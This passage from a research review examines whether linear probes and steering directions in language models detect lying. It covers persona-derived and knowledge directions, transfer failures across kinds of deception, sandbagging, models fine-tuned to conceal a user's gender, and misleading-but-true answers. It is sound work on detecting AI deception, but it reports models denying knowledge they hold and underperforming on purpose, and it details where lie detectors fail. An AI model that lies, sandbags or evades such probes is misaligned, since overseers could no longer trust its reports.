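Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, removed this shortcut by selecting only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, this gave 78 lies and 112 honest replies. They compared two kinds of direction on this set, both read from activations averaged over the reply at the model's middle layer.

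### Directions from role-play

The first kind comes from a method by Prasad Mahadik and Adrians Skapars. The model answers questions while playing deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower. The direction is the model's average activation when playing the deceptive characters minus its average when playing the honest ones. The method uses no examples of lies from the benchmark, so the direction can't overfit to them.

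The published deceptive characters lie mostly by controlling what they disclose. Al Zami and colleagues added four who pretend not to know things, including an "amnesiac witness" and a "feigned novice", and six honest characters, three who admit real ignorance and three who know the answer and give it. The direction extended with these characters had an AUROC of 0.912 on the full dataset, compared with 0.593 for the published direction.

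The improvement came largely from detecting the words of a denial. A direction built only from the ten new characters flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest claims to know the answer. On the identical replies, the published direction scored 0.715, the new one 0.712 and the extended one 0.721.

The three persona directions scored no higher than a random direction could by chance. Al Zami and colleagues computed the AUROC of 1,000 random vectors on the same replies. The middle 95% of these scores reached up to 0.733, and none of the persona directions exceeded that limit. If the lies and the honest denials had been two random samples from one population, the upper limit for groups of this size would have been only about 0.58. The higher limit suggests that the two groups differ along many directions. One likely reason is that they follow different questions.

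In 27 role-play scenarios that gave the model something to hide, steering with the extended direction reduced disclosure of the hidden fact from 0.48 to 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1. The published direction had the same effect, and two random directions had almost none. But the steered replies also sounded like the deceptive characters, so the direction may have reduced disclosure by making the model imitate their way of speaking.

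### A direction for knowledge

The other direction uses no characters. An AI assistant wrote 60 general questions that a large model can answer and 60 that nobody can, about unrecorded details of real places. Al Zami and colleagues put each question into the benchmark's template and wrote the reply themselves. Every question received the same two denials, "I do not know the answer." and "I don't know the answer to the question." They averaged the activations over each reply and computed

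$$v_{\text{know}} \propto \bar{h}_{\text{knows}} - \bar{h}_{\text{cannot}}$$

where $\bar{h}_{\text{knows}}$ is the average after answerable questions and $\bar{h}_{\text{cannot}}$ the average after unanswerable ones. Because the replies are the same on both sides, their wording cancels. A high score should mean that the model knows the answer it is denying.

The table shows how this direction and the extended persona direction performed at each model's middle layer. A score must exceed the value in the last column to beat the random directions.

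| Model | Lies / honest denials | Persona direction | Knowledge direction | Upper limit of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 494 / 729 | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 / 112 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 435 / 128 | 0.518 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34 / 85 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The result is strongest on Mistral, where the knowledge direction beat the random limit at all 16 depths that Al Zami and colleagues tested. On Llama it beat the limit at 15 of 16, although the 95% interval for the middle layer (0.728 to 0.852) just includes the limit. On Qwen, the limit falls well inside the interval. The direction failed on Gemma, but 34 lies are too few to be conclusive, and the Gemma replies shared only their opening sentence. Mistral is also an exception to the finding about persona directions, because the published persona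 direction scored 0.784 there and beat the random limit.

The score on Llama doesn't depend on the benchmark's exact template, since a version built without it scored 0.794. It doesn't depend on the particular questions either, since a second set, with answerable and unanswerable questions in matched pairs, gave almost the same vector (cosine 0.99). However, an ordinary probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions, following Zou and colleagues' method, scored 0.779 on the same replies, which is not significantly different from the knowledge direction's score.

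The main weakness is that the questions still differ. A classifier given only the text could distinguish the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time, and 86% of the time for the matched pairs. The direction might therefore respond partly to what a question is about. The benchmark's honest denials also involve questions that this model cannot answer, which are different from questions that nobody can answer.

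Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether hidden states predict a model's knowledge much better than simple features of the question do. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states improved predictions of whether a model would answer correctly by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, such as the question's category. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports probes that separated known from unknown questions with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.95 on three models, while question length and the popularity of the subject gave at most 0.60. Models seem to represent whether they know something, but a crude proxy for a question's difficulty can sometimes predict whether they know the answer nearly as well as their hidden states can.

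The cleanest control would keep the question and reply the same and change only the model's knowledge. Al Zami and colleagues came close to this with Gender-Secret, a fine-tuned Llama from Liars' Bench that has learned the user's gender and denies knowing it. A knowledge direction built inside this model scored 0.861, just above the random limit of 0.824. The equivalent score for the original Llama on the same transcripts was 0.629, so the text alone doesn't explain the result. However, the lies and honest denials again concerned different topics, and the same test on Mistral gave 0.440, slightly worse than guessing.

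### A knowledge signal or a mismatch signal?

A direction could perfectly separate lies from honest replies among identical denials without representing honesty. Let $b = +1$ if the model believes it knows the answer and $-1$ otherwise, and let $a = +1$ if it claims to know and $-1$ otherwise. As before, a reply is honest when $ab = +1$. Every reply in the test is a denial, so $a = -1$, and a reply is honest exactly when $b = -1$. A direction that represents only whether the model believes it knows the answer would therefore get a perfect score.

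| Does the model know? | What it says | Score on a knowledge signal | Score on a mismatch signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | "I don't know" (lie) | High | High |
| No | "I don't know" (honest) | Low | Low |
| Yes | "I know" (honest) | High | Low |
| No | "I know" (false claim) | Low | High |

The identical-reply test covers only the top two rows, where the signals agree. To distinguish the signals, we also need replies in which the model claims to know.

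The way Al Zami and colleagues built the direction has the same limitation. Suppose the activation contains both signals, so that

$$x = c + b\,u + a\,v + ab\,w$$

with knowledge along $u$, the claim along $v$ and honesty along $w$. In the scripted replies $a$ is always $-1$, and subtracting the unanswerable average from the answerable one gives $2(u - w)$. This is a mixture of knowledge and dishonesty in unknown proportions. If we repeated the procedure with the scripted reply "I know the answer", we would get $2(u + w)$. Subtracting the original difference from this one leaves $4w$, which contains only honesty. The experiment would be cheap, since it needs the same questions and one more scripted sentence.

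Two of Al Zami and colleagues' results suggest that the mixture is mostly knowledge. On Llama's full dataset, where most honest replies claim knowledge, the direction had an AUROC of 0.865. When they removed the part of the direction that responds to the wording of a denial, the AUROC fell to 0.349, meaning that honest replies usually scored higher than lies. With a mismatch signal, lies should still have scored higher. These results aren't decisive, because the removed part could also have included some of a mismatch signal.

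The other result comes from a small steering experiment. Subtracting the direction raised Llama's denials of knowledge from 5% to 70% without any pressure to lie, while random directions of the same size raised them by at most 10 percentage points. If the direction signalled lying, subtracting it should have made false denials less likely. The model still gave the answers when asked for them directly. One explanation is that the model uses this signal to report on its own knowledge, and that lowering the signal made it underestimate what it knew. Adding the direction had no usable effect, and Al Zami and colleagues regard these runs as only suggestive.

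If that explanation is right, the steered model wasn't lying, because it no longer believed that it knew the answers. Some of the benchmark's labels are doubtful for the same reason. A model that can answer a question may not believe that it can, and so may sincerely deny knowing the answer.

A knowledge signal can still make a useful lie detector. When a model denies knowing something, an investigator can compare the denial in the transcript with the knowledge score. But the investigator is then comparing belief with assertion, and the model may not have done so itself. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* draws a similar distinction. A model must represent its decision to refuse a question, since it makes that decision itself, but it need not represent whether its answer is correct. By the same reasoning, a model that denies knowledge has to represent the denial,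 but it can produce a lie without representing it as one.

### How much the output already reveals

Researchers would not need a knowledge direction if the model's output revealed the same information. That output includes the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, as well as the words it chooses. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied a small Qwen model that answered "YES" every time they asked whether a conclusion followed from some premises, even though half of the 1,200 conclusions were invalid. A linear probe still distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

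The gap between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" also ranked the conclusions well, with an AUROC of 0.887. This suggests that the model wasn't concealing what it knew, although it looks as if it was. The model favoured "YES" so strongly that even its lowest scores were above the point where its answer would change to "NO". Moving that point raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%, and showing it four worked examples did about as well. In an 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008.

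This case shows that a probe can disagree with a model's answer without the model lying. A detector that treated every such mismatch as a lie would report hundreds of lies, although a bias towards one word explains most of the errors. The two views of belief from the previous section also give different results here. Judged by its consistent answers, the model believes that every conclusion is valid, but its activations represent about half of them as invalid.

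*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports similarly small gains for ordinary mistakes by a Qwen and a Llama model. Adding hidden states to output information raised the AUROC for detecting errors by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions. The gain was under 0.005 on a task about whether identifiers existed in a knowledge base, but the detector that used only the output was already close to perfect there.

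None of these models had a reason to hide anything, so the results may not carry over to lies. Villuri and colleagues reserve the term "concealment" for cases where the right answer can be recovered with a probe but not from the output scores. A model that lies well might be such a case, and a direction would then provide information that the output scores don't. To show this for a particular lie, researchers would have to compare the direction with the output probabilities as well as with the words.

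### Models with verified beliefs

All of these tests depend on knowing what the model believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. For instance, one of the Gender-Secret models from Liars' Bench assumed that the user was male in only 49% of new situations where gender was relevant. A model like that may have learned to recite a denial without believing that the denial is false, so a direction that fails on it hasn't necessarily missed a lie.

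Cooney and colleagues also checked a set of hazardous questions closely related to the knowledge reports. Their automated reviewer disagreed with 34% of the labels on Llama's supposed lies and 13% of those on its honest answers. Both sets of questions come from the same source, so similar errors could affect Al Zami and colleagues' results. Random errors would usually pull an AUROC towards 0.5, making a good direction look worse than it is.

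To get more reliable labels, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Some believe that the user is a woman, or a man, but deny having any information about the user's gender. Others deliberately do badly on maths questions in English. The models discuss the secret openly in their written reasoning, then deny it in the reply. Cooney and colleagues discarded every example in which the reasoning didn't clearly mention the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected other tasks. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman should choose the feminine form of the verb when translating "I went to the bakery" into French. The models trained to hold a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of such cases when built from the older Qwen and 78% when built from the newer one.

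The wording stays nearly constant across the test questions. The models are lying when they deny knowing the user's gender, but honest when they deny knowing the user's hair colour. The table compares three detectors on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie. The figures are median balanced accuracies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest replies, so guessing scores 0.5.

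| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Classifier using the model's answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The probe trained on instructions still ranked the trained lies fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75, so part of its failure came from a threshold that no longer fitted. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but the comparison favours it because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies that showed up in the reasoning. They point out that verified test sets in general leave out the lies that nobody knows how to detect, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection.

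The probe on "Did you lie?" comes closest to testing for a mismatch. After the model has replied, the researchers ask it whether it lied and read the activation at its yes-or-no answer. The training examples include honest models that say no, liars that confess and liars that say no. Because "No" is sometimes honest and sometimes a lie, the probe can't separate those cases from the answer alone. When a prompt gave a model the secret about the user's gender, this probe reached 0.85, while the other two detectors stayed near chance. Its lower score on the fine-tuned models therefore seems to come from the fine-tuning rather than the kind of lie.

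The result gives some support to the idea that models can represent a mismatch between their reply and their belief, but it doesn't establish a single honesty direction. Cooney and colleagues chose among linear and nonlinear classifiers, and their training examples still paired lies with instructions to lie. The model may also compare its reply with its belief only once it gets the follow-up question, in which case the signal wouldn't have been there when it lied.

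## Do different kinds of dishonesty share one direction?

Models can lie by denying something they know, inventing a fact, agreeing with a user's mistake or failing a test on purpose. If a single direction represents honesty, a probe that learns this direction from one kind of lie should also detect the others. In many experiments from 2026, probes failed to do this. They were often nearly perfect on the kind of lie they were trained on but unreliable on the rest. These failures could mean that there is no shared direction, or only that the probes learned the wrong one.

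### What a shared direction predicts

A probe trained on one kind of lie can rank another kind backwards, even when a single direction would detect both. Researchers who study lie detection usually give lies the high scores, which reverses the sign of an honesty direction. Suppose that lies of kind A shift the average activation by $(1, 2)$ relative to honest replies, and lies of kind B shift it by $(1, -2)$. The two shifts share the component $(1, 0)$. The simplest kind of probe uses the average shift as its direction, so training on A gives $(1, 2)$. Lies of kind B then change the score by $1 \times 1 + 2 \times (-2) = -3$ on average, so the probe ranks them below honest replies. Averaging the two shifts gives the direction $(1, 0)$, which detects both kinds.

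A single direction can detect several kinds of lie even if each kind shifts the activation in its own, unrelated direction. If lies of kind A shift it by $(1, 0)$ and lies of kind B shift it by $(0, 1)$, a probe trained on A has an AUROC of 0.5 on B, but the direction $(1, 1)$ detects both. In general, some direction gives every kind of lie a higher average score than honest replies, unless some or all of the shifts cancel when added with positive weights. A handful of unrelated shifts in thousands of dimensions won't cancel.

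Combining directions makes each kind of dishonesty harder to detect. If four kinds produce perpendicular shifts of equal size, the combined direction captures only half of each shift. If each kind's own direction had an AUROC of 0.998, the combined direction would have an AUROC of about 0.92, assuming the scores are normally distributed with equal spread in every direction.

Another hypothesis is that a detector must use several coordinates in a low-dimensional subspace at once. It might also need a nonlinear combination of features, such as the product of belief and assertion in the four-case example.

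A direction that detects every kind of lie is weak evidence that the model represents them all in the same way, because training can build such a direction by combining unrelated ones. The evidence is stronger if a direction learned from some kinds of lie also detects a kind that the researchers left out.

### Where transfer fails

Kumar ran one of the broadest tests, using Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters (*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, 2026). The deception came from role-play, the MASK benchmark, and instructions to answer factual questions falsely. Kumar set out four hypotheses in advance: that deception lies along a single direction, that it occupies a subspace, that it fills a cone, and that probes only detect the model's uncertainty about the next token.

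On the factual questions, linear probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998. The single-direction hypothesis required a probe trained on one source to reach 0.90 on the others, but the probes scored well below that. Kumar retrained the probes at the layer that worked best for the new source, but this didn't help. Kumar concluded that the directions for different kinds of deception differ. That is probably right, but $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$ in the example above also differ. The result is evidence that the trained directions aren't shared across kinds of deception, but another direction could be.

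Some probes that fail to transfer tend to score honest and dishonest responses in reverse. The LessWrong post *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* applied probes trained on role-play to sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. The AUROC was below 0.3 in all five models. Flipping the sign of every score raised it to between 0.73 and 0.84, but one needs labelled examples of the new kind of lie to know to do this. A consistent reversal shows that the probe's direction carries information about sandbagging. It could arise as in the toy example, from source-specific parts that point in opposite directions and outweigh a shared part.

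In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined whether the prompts caused such failures. Using a version of Zou and colleagues' method, they trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and no other factor explained more than 3%.

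With the usual instructions, the probe's AUROC was only 0.374 on the part of MASK that concerns known facts. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, but truthfully answered a question about software problems with the 737 MAX. The probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained with instructions about overt lies classified it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the first probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

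They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffs, white lies, forgery and concealment. On MASK's known facts, the probe for dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. Averaged over ten datasets, the original probe scored 0.689, the best single replacement 0.721, and the best specialised probe for each dataset 0.797. The last figure is optimistic because they chose each specialised probe after seeing its results. In a fairer test on synthetic examples, where they knew the kind of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only 8.

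Natarajan and colleagues sensibly conclude that developers should match probes to the deception they are worried about, but the evidence against a shared direction is weaker than the paper's title suggests. They trained each candidate for the single best probe on one pair of instructions, never on several kinds of deception together. The specialist probes also overlapped a great deal. Their scores fell into four groups, and the six probes in one group, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, had an average correlation of 0.85. This looks more like a few partly shared directions than 16 separate ones.

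### Several dimensions or a product

Kumar tested the subspace hypothesis by giving a linear classifier only the leading principal components. With one component, the AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 across models. With five, it was above 0.90 for every model, and with 50 it was at least 0.994. Kumar interpreted this as rejecting the single-direction hypothesis.

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. A linear classifier that uses 50 components combines them into one score, so it is equivalent to a single direction in the original space. The ordinary probe was also a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998 on the factual questions. The test shows that the deception direction isn't the axis of greatest variation, but there was little reason to expect it to be. Kumar also compared the components with randomly permuted data and found no statistically significant subspace for any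 one kind of deception. Kumar concluded that the signal is spread over many weak features, but even if it is, a single direction can still combine them.

The abstract leaves the cone hypothesis unresolved. Even if deceptive activations fill a cone, one direction can detect all of them as long as the cone is narrower than half the space. The results count against the uncertainty hypothesis, because the correlation between probe scores and uncertainty never exceeded 0.454, and removing the effect of uncertainty lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004. The probes were therefore detecting something other than uncertainty, but not necessarily deception. On factual questions, 29 to 41% of the supposed lies may have been correct answers, given despite the instruction to lie.

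Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether detectors need products of features. They compared an ordinary linear probe with a quadratic one, which computes

$$f(h) = w^\top h + h^\top W h + b$$

The middle term is a weighted sum of products of pairs of entries in the activation $h$, with the weights given by the matrix $W$. A probe with this term can solve the four-case example.

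The training data included invented facts, omissions and exaggerations, and the tests came from four parts of Liars' Bench. On Mistral Small 3.1 24B, the linear probe had an average AUROC of 0.47 and the quadratic probe 0.42. On Gemma 2 27B, the quadratic probe did better on some tests, most clearly on the knowledge reports from the previous section, where it scored 0.54, which is close to guessing, and the linear probe scored 0.35.

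Using products of features therefore didn't fix the failure to transfer. This is only modest evidence against the nonlinear hypothesis, because a quadratic probe can learn the wrong thing from narrow data just as a linear one can.

Linear probes that Moustafa and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset did much better. For Mistral, they scored 1.00 on two of the datasets, about 0.95 on the knowledge reports, and 0.75 to 0.82 on the fourth, in which models choose wrong answers to hazardous questions. These probes read the activation after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive, so they may use a judgement the model makes only when asked. Still, the difference between lies and honest replies was linearly readable within each dataset, even though probes trained on other lies failed to detect it.

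On the knowledge reports, both kinds of probe had AUROCs of only 0.12 to 0.16 on Mistral. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents direct fabrications and denials of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler explanation is that the probes treat all denials as honest. Flagging every denial as a lie gives an AUROC of 0.916 on Llama's knowledge reports, so a probe that did the opposite would score 0.084. The result also depends on the layer. Al Zami and colleagues trained two probes on the same honest and dishonest instructions, and on Llama's knowledge reports the layer 20 probe had an AUROC of 0.109 and the layer 40 probe had 0.936.

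### Finding the shared part

If narrow training data cause the failures, broader data should fix them without changing the form of the probe. Kumar found this for writing style. A probe trained on plain text from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma had an average AUROC of 0.485 across eight styles, including pirate, Shakespearean and sarcastic. After training on plain text and four of the styles, a linear probe scored 0.983 on the other four, so the original probe failed because of the direction it had learned.

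von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, report something similar for features that often accompany the truth, such as obeying instructions. Eight earlier linear probes each failed at least one of three tests that set truth against such a feature. A new linear probe with different training data passed all three.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) removed parts of the activations without changing the training examples. They trained probes on role-play lies by Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on sandbagging and two insider-trading datasets, Report and Confirm. They split the activations into 100 principal components and searched for a small set on which the role-play probe worked well on other datasets.

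| Probe | Insider trading, Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with labels from the test dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on the test dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The second row matters most because it shows that, with the right components, role-play lies contained nearly all the information needed to detect the other lies. The search needed only 8 to 15 components, and the probe's weights still came entirely from role-play. The full probe had given too much weight to features specific to role-play.

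This is good evidence that role-play lies share something with each of the other kinds of dishonesty, but not that one direction works for all of them. The search used labelled examples from each test dataset and chose a different set of components for each, with only five components appearing in more than one set. The method in the third row avoids this problem. Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each component from the examples that scored highest and lowest on it, then rate how well the contrast would generalize to other situations. The 19 components chosen this way gave a single probe for all the tests, which closed 78% of the gap on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging.

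One can also train a single probe on all the kinds of lie together. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.3 70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, using true and false statements of five types (definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics), older deception benchmarks, and sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. Probes trained on one type of statement worked on the other four, but their AUROC on sycophantic lies was only about 0.55. A single probe trained on all of these datasets did well on each of them.

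Ying and colleagues conclude that directions of varying generality coexist, and that failed transfer between two kinds of lie doesn't rule out a general direction. The joint probe's success proves the second point, but the probe learned from every kind of lie it had to detect, so we would expect it to succeed even if those kinds had little in common. Steering results suggest that the general direction may combine separate directions for different kinds of lie. Steering a smaller Llama model along most of the specialised directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers to factual questions, while steering along the general one slightly reduced it. Ying and colleagues suggest that perhaps only the specialised directions influence the output. But the test used only factual questions, which put a direction that mixes facts with sycophancy at a disadvantage.

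One of their datasets also uses a different notion of honesty. They told the model to pretend to be dishonest and then counted true statements as lies, because the user expected false ones. But if the model says something true that it believes, it is being honest in the narrow sense, whatever the user expects. A direction that matches these labels tracks compliance with the user's expectations at least some of the time. The joint probe's success on this dataset is therefore evidence against interpreting it as a measure of narrow honesty.

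Tests that leave out one kind of lie are more convincing. On Llama, Al Zami and colleagues found that probes trained on one dataset had an average AUROC of 0.732 on the others. When they trained on five datasets together and tested on the sixth, the average rose to 0.850, or 0.915 without the knowledge reports. This improvement suggests that the different kinds of lie have something in common, but it may not be honesty. Without the knowledge reports, the best direction scored 0.936, and it came from comparing characters who flatter people with characters who refuse to, with no deceptive characters in either group.

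Al Zami and colleagues' extended persona direction also transferred better than single-dataset probes on Llama, Mistral and Gemma. On Qwen2.5 72B it did worse, scoring 0.453 to the probes' 0.559, and getting Qwen to stay in character more often barely helped. A persona direction constructed differently reached 0.725 on the same model, so the low score counts only against the extended direction in Qwen.

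*Rift* (2026) reports that a linear deception probe can transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 and SmolLM2, and across languages and prompt templates. This suggests that different models share some linear structure, but changing the template is a weaker test than changing the kind of dishonesty.

A direction that ranks every kind of lie well may still need a different threshold for each kind. Al Zami and colleagues' layer-40 probe ranked the knowledge reports well but flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's standard threshold.

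### Lies with and without instructions

Most of the training data come from models that researchers told to lie, but the lies that matter most are those that models tell without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt described a scenario, stated a fact, and asked a question about it. In the instructed version, the prompt told the model either to be honest or to deceive by inventing or omitting something. In the spontaneous version, the scenario only gave the model an incentive to deceive, and another language model judged whether the answer was deceptive.

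Luikham averaged the activations over the replies and computed a deception direction for each version. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, whereas two unrelated directions would typically have about 0.01. The cosine would be 0.5 if each direction were the sum of a shared part and a separate part of equal length, with the shared part and both separate parts perpendicular to one another. The result supports a shared component and is evidence against the two kinds of deception having exactly the same direction.

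Probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. Probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception itself. When Luikham tested whether probes could distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty, those trained on instructed deception recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions. They classified 99.5% of honest replies correctly, so they were strongly biased towards labelling replies as honest. Instructions may produce a strong signal that spontaneous deception lacks, in which case a probe trained on spontaneous deception would have to rely on what the two have in common.

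The steering results showed the opposite. Luikham computed new directions from the last token of the prompt, then added them to or subtracted them from the activations while the model replied. The table gives the judging model's average deception score, from 0 to 100. For the instructed prompts, the model was told to deceive when the direction was subtracted and to be honest when it was added.

| Prompt | Unsteered | Instructed direction: subtracted / added | Spontaneous direction: subtracted / added |
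|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to fabricate | 6.2 | 1.3 / 84.8 | 3.6 / 45.9 |
| Incentive to omit | 49.7 | 17.4 / 75.5 | 14.0 / 87.8 |
| Instructed, fabrication | 92.8 deceptive, 0.0 honest | 6.9 / 78.3 | 37.8 / 22.4 |
| Instructed, omission | 80.2 deceptive, 1.1 honest | 14.3 / 82.1 | 40.2 / 80.9 |

Directions from either the instructed or the spontaneous setting changed behaviour in both, and the instructed ones usually had the larger effect. The model seldom fabricated without instructions, so Luikham also looked at only the cases where it did. Subtracting the instructed direction made the model honest in 97% of them, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction and an average of 35% for random ones.

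The two directions were almost unrelated at the last prompt token, with a cosine of 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission. However, Luikham measured this at layer 35 and steered at layers 19 to 32. A probe at that token predicted with only 53% accuracy whether the model was about to deceive spontaneously. Quite different vectors can apparently push a model towards honesty or deception, so successful steering across settings is weak evidence for one shared direction. The judge also rated only the replies, so it is unclear whether the steered model still represented the facts in its prompt as true.

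In *Caught and Corrected*, Glover reports a single direction that works for both detecting and correcting lies the models chose themselves. Within a scenario, it separated deceptive from honest replies with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97 on three Gemma 3 models and Llama 3.3 70B. Steering with it pushed the models towards the truth even when the prompt ordered them to keep lying. This is some evidence that chosen and ordered lies share a direction, at least for steering.

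### Misleading with true statements

People can deceive without saying anything they believe to be false, as Mary did when she deceived John about Valentino. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested whether truth probes detect answers like hers. He wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that isn't false. For the question of what a hippopotamus eats, the honest answer is that it is a herbivore, the lie is that it is a carnivore, and the misleading answer is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras.

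Some models could pick out the misleading answers after seeing two examples. Gemma 2 9B chose them for 74 of the 97 questions, Llama 3.1 8B for 67, and Mistral 7B for only 22. Berger then ran every answer through the models and classified the activations with probes trained on true and false statements. Some probes were trained on bare statements, and others on statements that answered a question in a short dialogue. The table shows how often the probes flagged each type of answer as false.

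| Model and training | Lies | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, bare statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama, dialogue | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma, bare statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma, dialogue | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral, bare statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral, dialogue | 65% | 83% | 19% |

All three probes trained on bare statements detected lies significantly more often than misleading answers. Training on dialogue reduced the difference for Llama and Gemma and reversed it for Mistral, although Mistral's probes were poor at telling true statements from false ones. Berger suggests that the dialogue probes may have picked up something about deceptiveness as well as truth.

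The probes may also have responded to relevance. The sentence about predators is a strange reply to a question about hippopotamuses, and a probe could flag it for that reason alone. True but irrelevant replies that mislead nobody would be a useful control. Berger also supplied the answers during the probing test, so the activations show how the models represented misleading text, not what happens inside a model when it tries to mislead.

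The result means different things for an honesty direction depending on how honesty is defined. In the narrow sense, an answer that the model believes to be true is honest even if it misleads, so the probes were wrong to flag about half of the misleading answers. In a wider sense that counts misleading as dishonest, they failed to detect about half of the misleading answers. That counts against truth directions as detectors of dishonesty in the wider sense, but Berger didn't train any probe on misleading answers, so a single direction that covers both lying and misleading could still exist.

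The narrow hypothesis could also explain several of the other failures. Natarajan and colleagues' 16 kinds of deception include evasion, concealment and partial truths. None of these requires the speaker to say something they disbelieve, so we wouldn't expect a narrow honesty direction to respond to them. The failures on MASK and on sandbagging are stronger evidence against the narrow hypothesis, because there the model typically gives an answer that contradicts what it says elsewhere.

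Some evidence suggests that one direction covers more than lies. Luikham's two-way probe for spontaneous deception treated fabrications and omissions as one class and reached an AUROC of 0.981 with a single linear score. But the probe was trained on both, so it could have combined separate directions. A stronger test would train a probe on lies alone and check whether it separates misleading answers from equally relevant honest ones.

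Berger proposes that a detector instead check whether the model expects its answer to give the listener a belief that the model considers false. This could work because language models seem to represent what other people believe as well as what is true. Such a detector would classify Mary's answer correctly. Like narrow honesty, it involves a comparison, here between the model's belief and the belief it expects to create.

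## Could a direction stand for a disposition to be honest?

A mismatch signal represents a result: whether an assertion agrees with a belief. A direction might instead represent a cause, namely a setting that makes the model say what it believes. Let $s = +1$ when the model is in this setting and $s = -1$ when it is in one that makes it say the opposite. For a claim that the model either asserts or denies, its answer is then

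$$a = sb$$

Multiplying both sides by $b$ gives $ab = s$, because $b^2$ is always 1. The honesty of the assertion therefore equals the setting, as long as the model acts on that setting. Honesty is still a relation between belief and assertion, but the model can produce that relation without checking whether it holds. It needs only one variable, which is no more relational than a setting for replying in French.

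The case for a single direction is strongest if the direction stands for a disposition to be honest. A model that can follow instructions to lie or to be honest has to carry something like $s$ from the instruction to the point where it chooses an answer. The original honesty direction also fits this reading better than the relational one. Zou and colleagues supplied the same true statement after both instructions, so the assertion presumably matched the model's belief both times, but the direction still distinguished the two runs.

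The setting requires much less than the virtue Miller describes, since it needs no good motive and might last for only one reply. A model in the honest setting can also make statements that don't reflect its beliefs. For example, it might invent a date it has no belief about, and a direction for the setting would not reveal this.

### How one vector can correct opposite lies

Suppose a lying model denies that Paris is in France and asserts that Paris is in Italy. Honesty steering has to push the first answer towards "true" and the second towards "false", but it adds the same vector both times. If everything after the steered layer were linear, the vector would shift both answers in the same direction, so correcting one lie would reinforce the other. The vector therefore can't contain the comparison between what the model believes and what it answers.

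The vector can, however, switch on a later computation that uses the belief. If later layers compute $sb$, changing $s$ from −1 to +1 moves the answer from −1 to +1 when $b = +1$, and from +1 to −1 when $b = -1$. Two ReLU units can compute this product, just as they could compute $ab$. A vector that only favours one answer would push answers the same way whatever $b$ is. When Tiwari and colleagues deleted features related to a truth probe, for example, nearly all the changed answers in one batch went from True to False.

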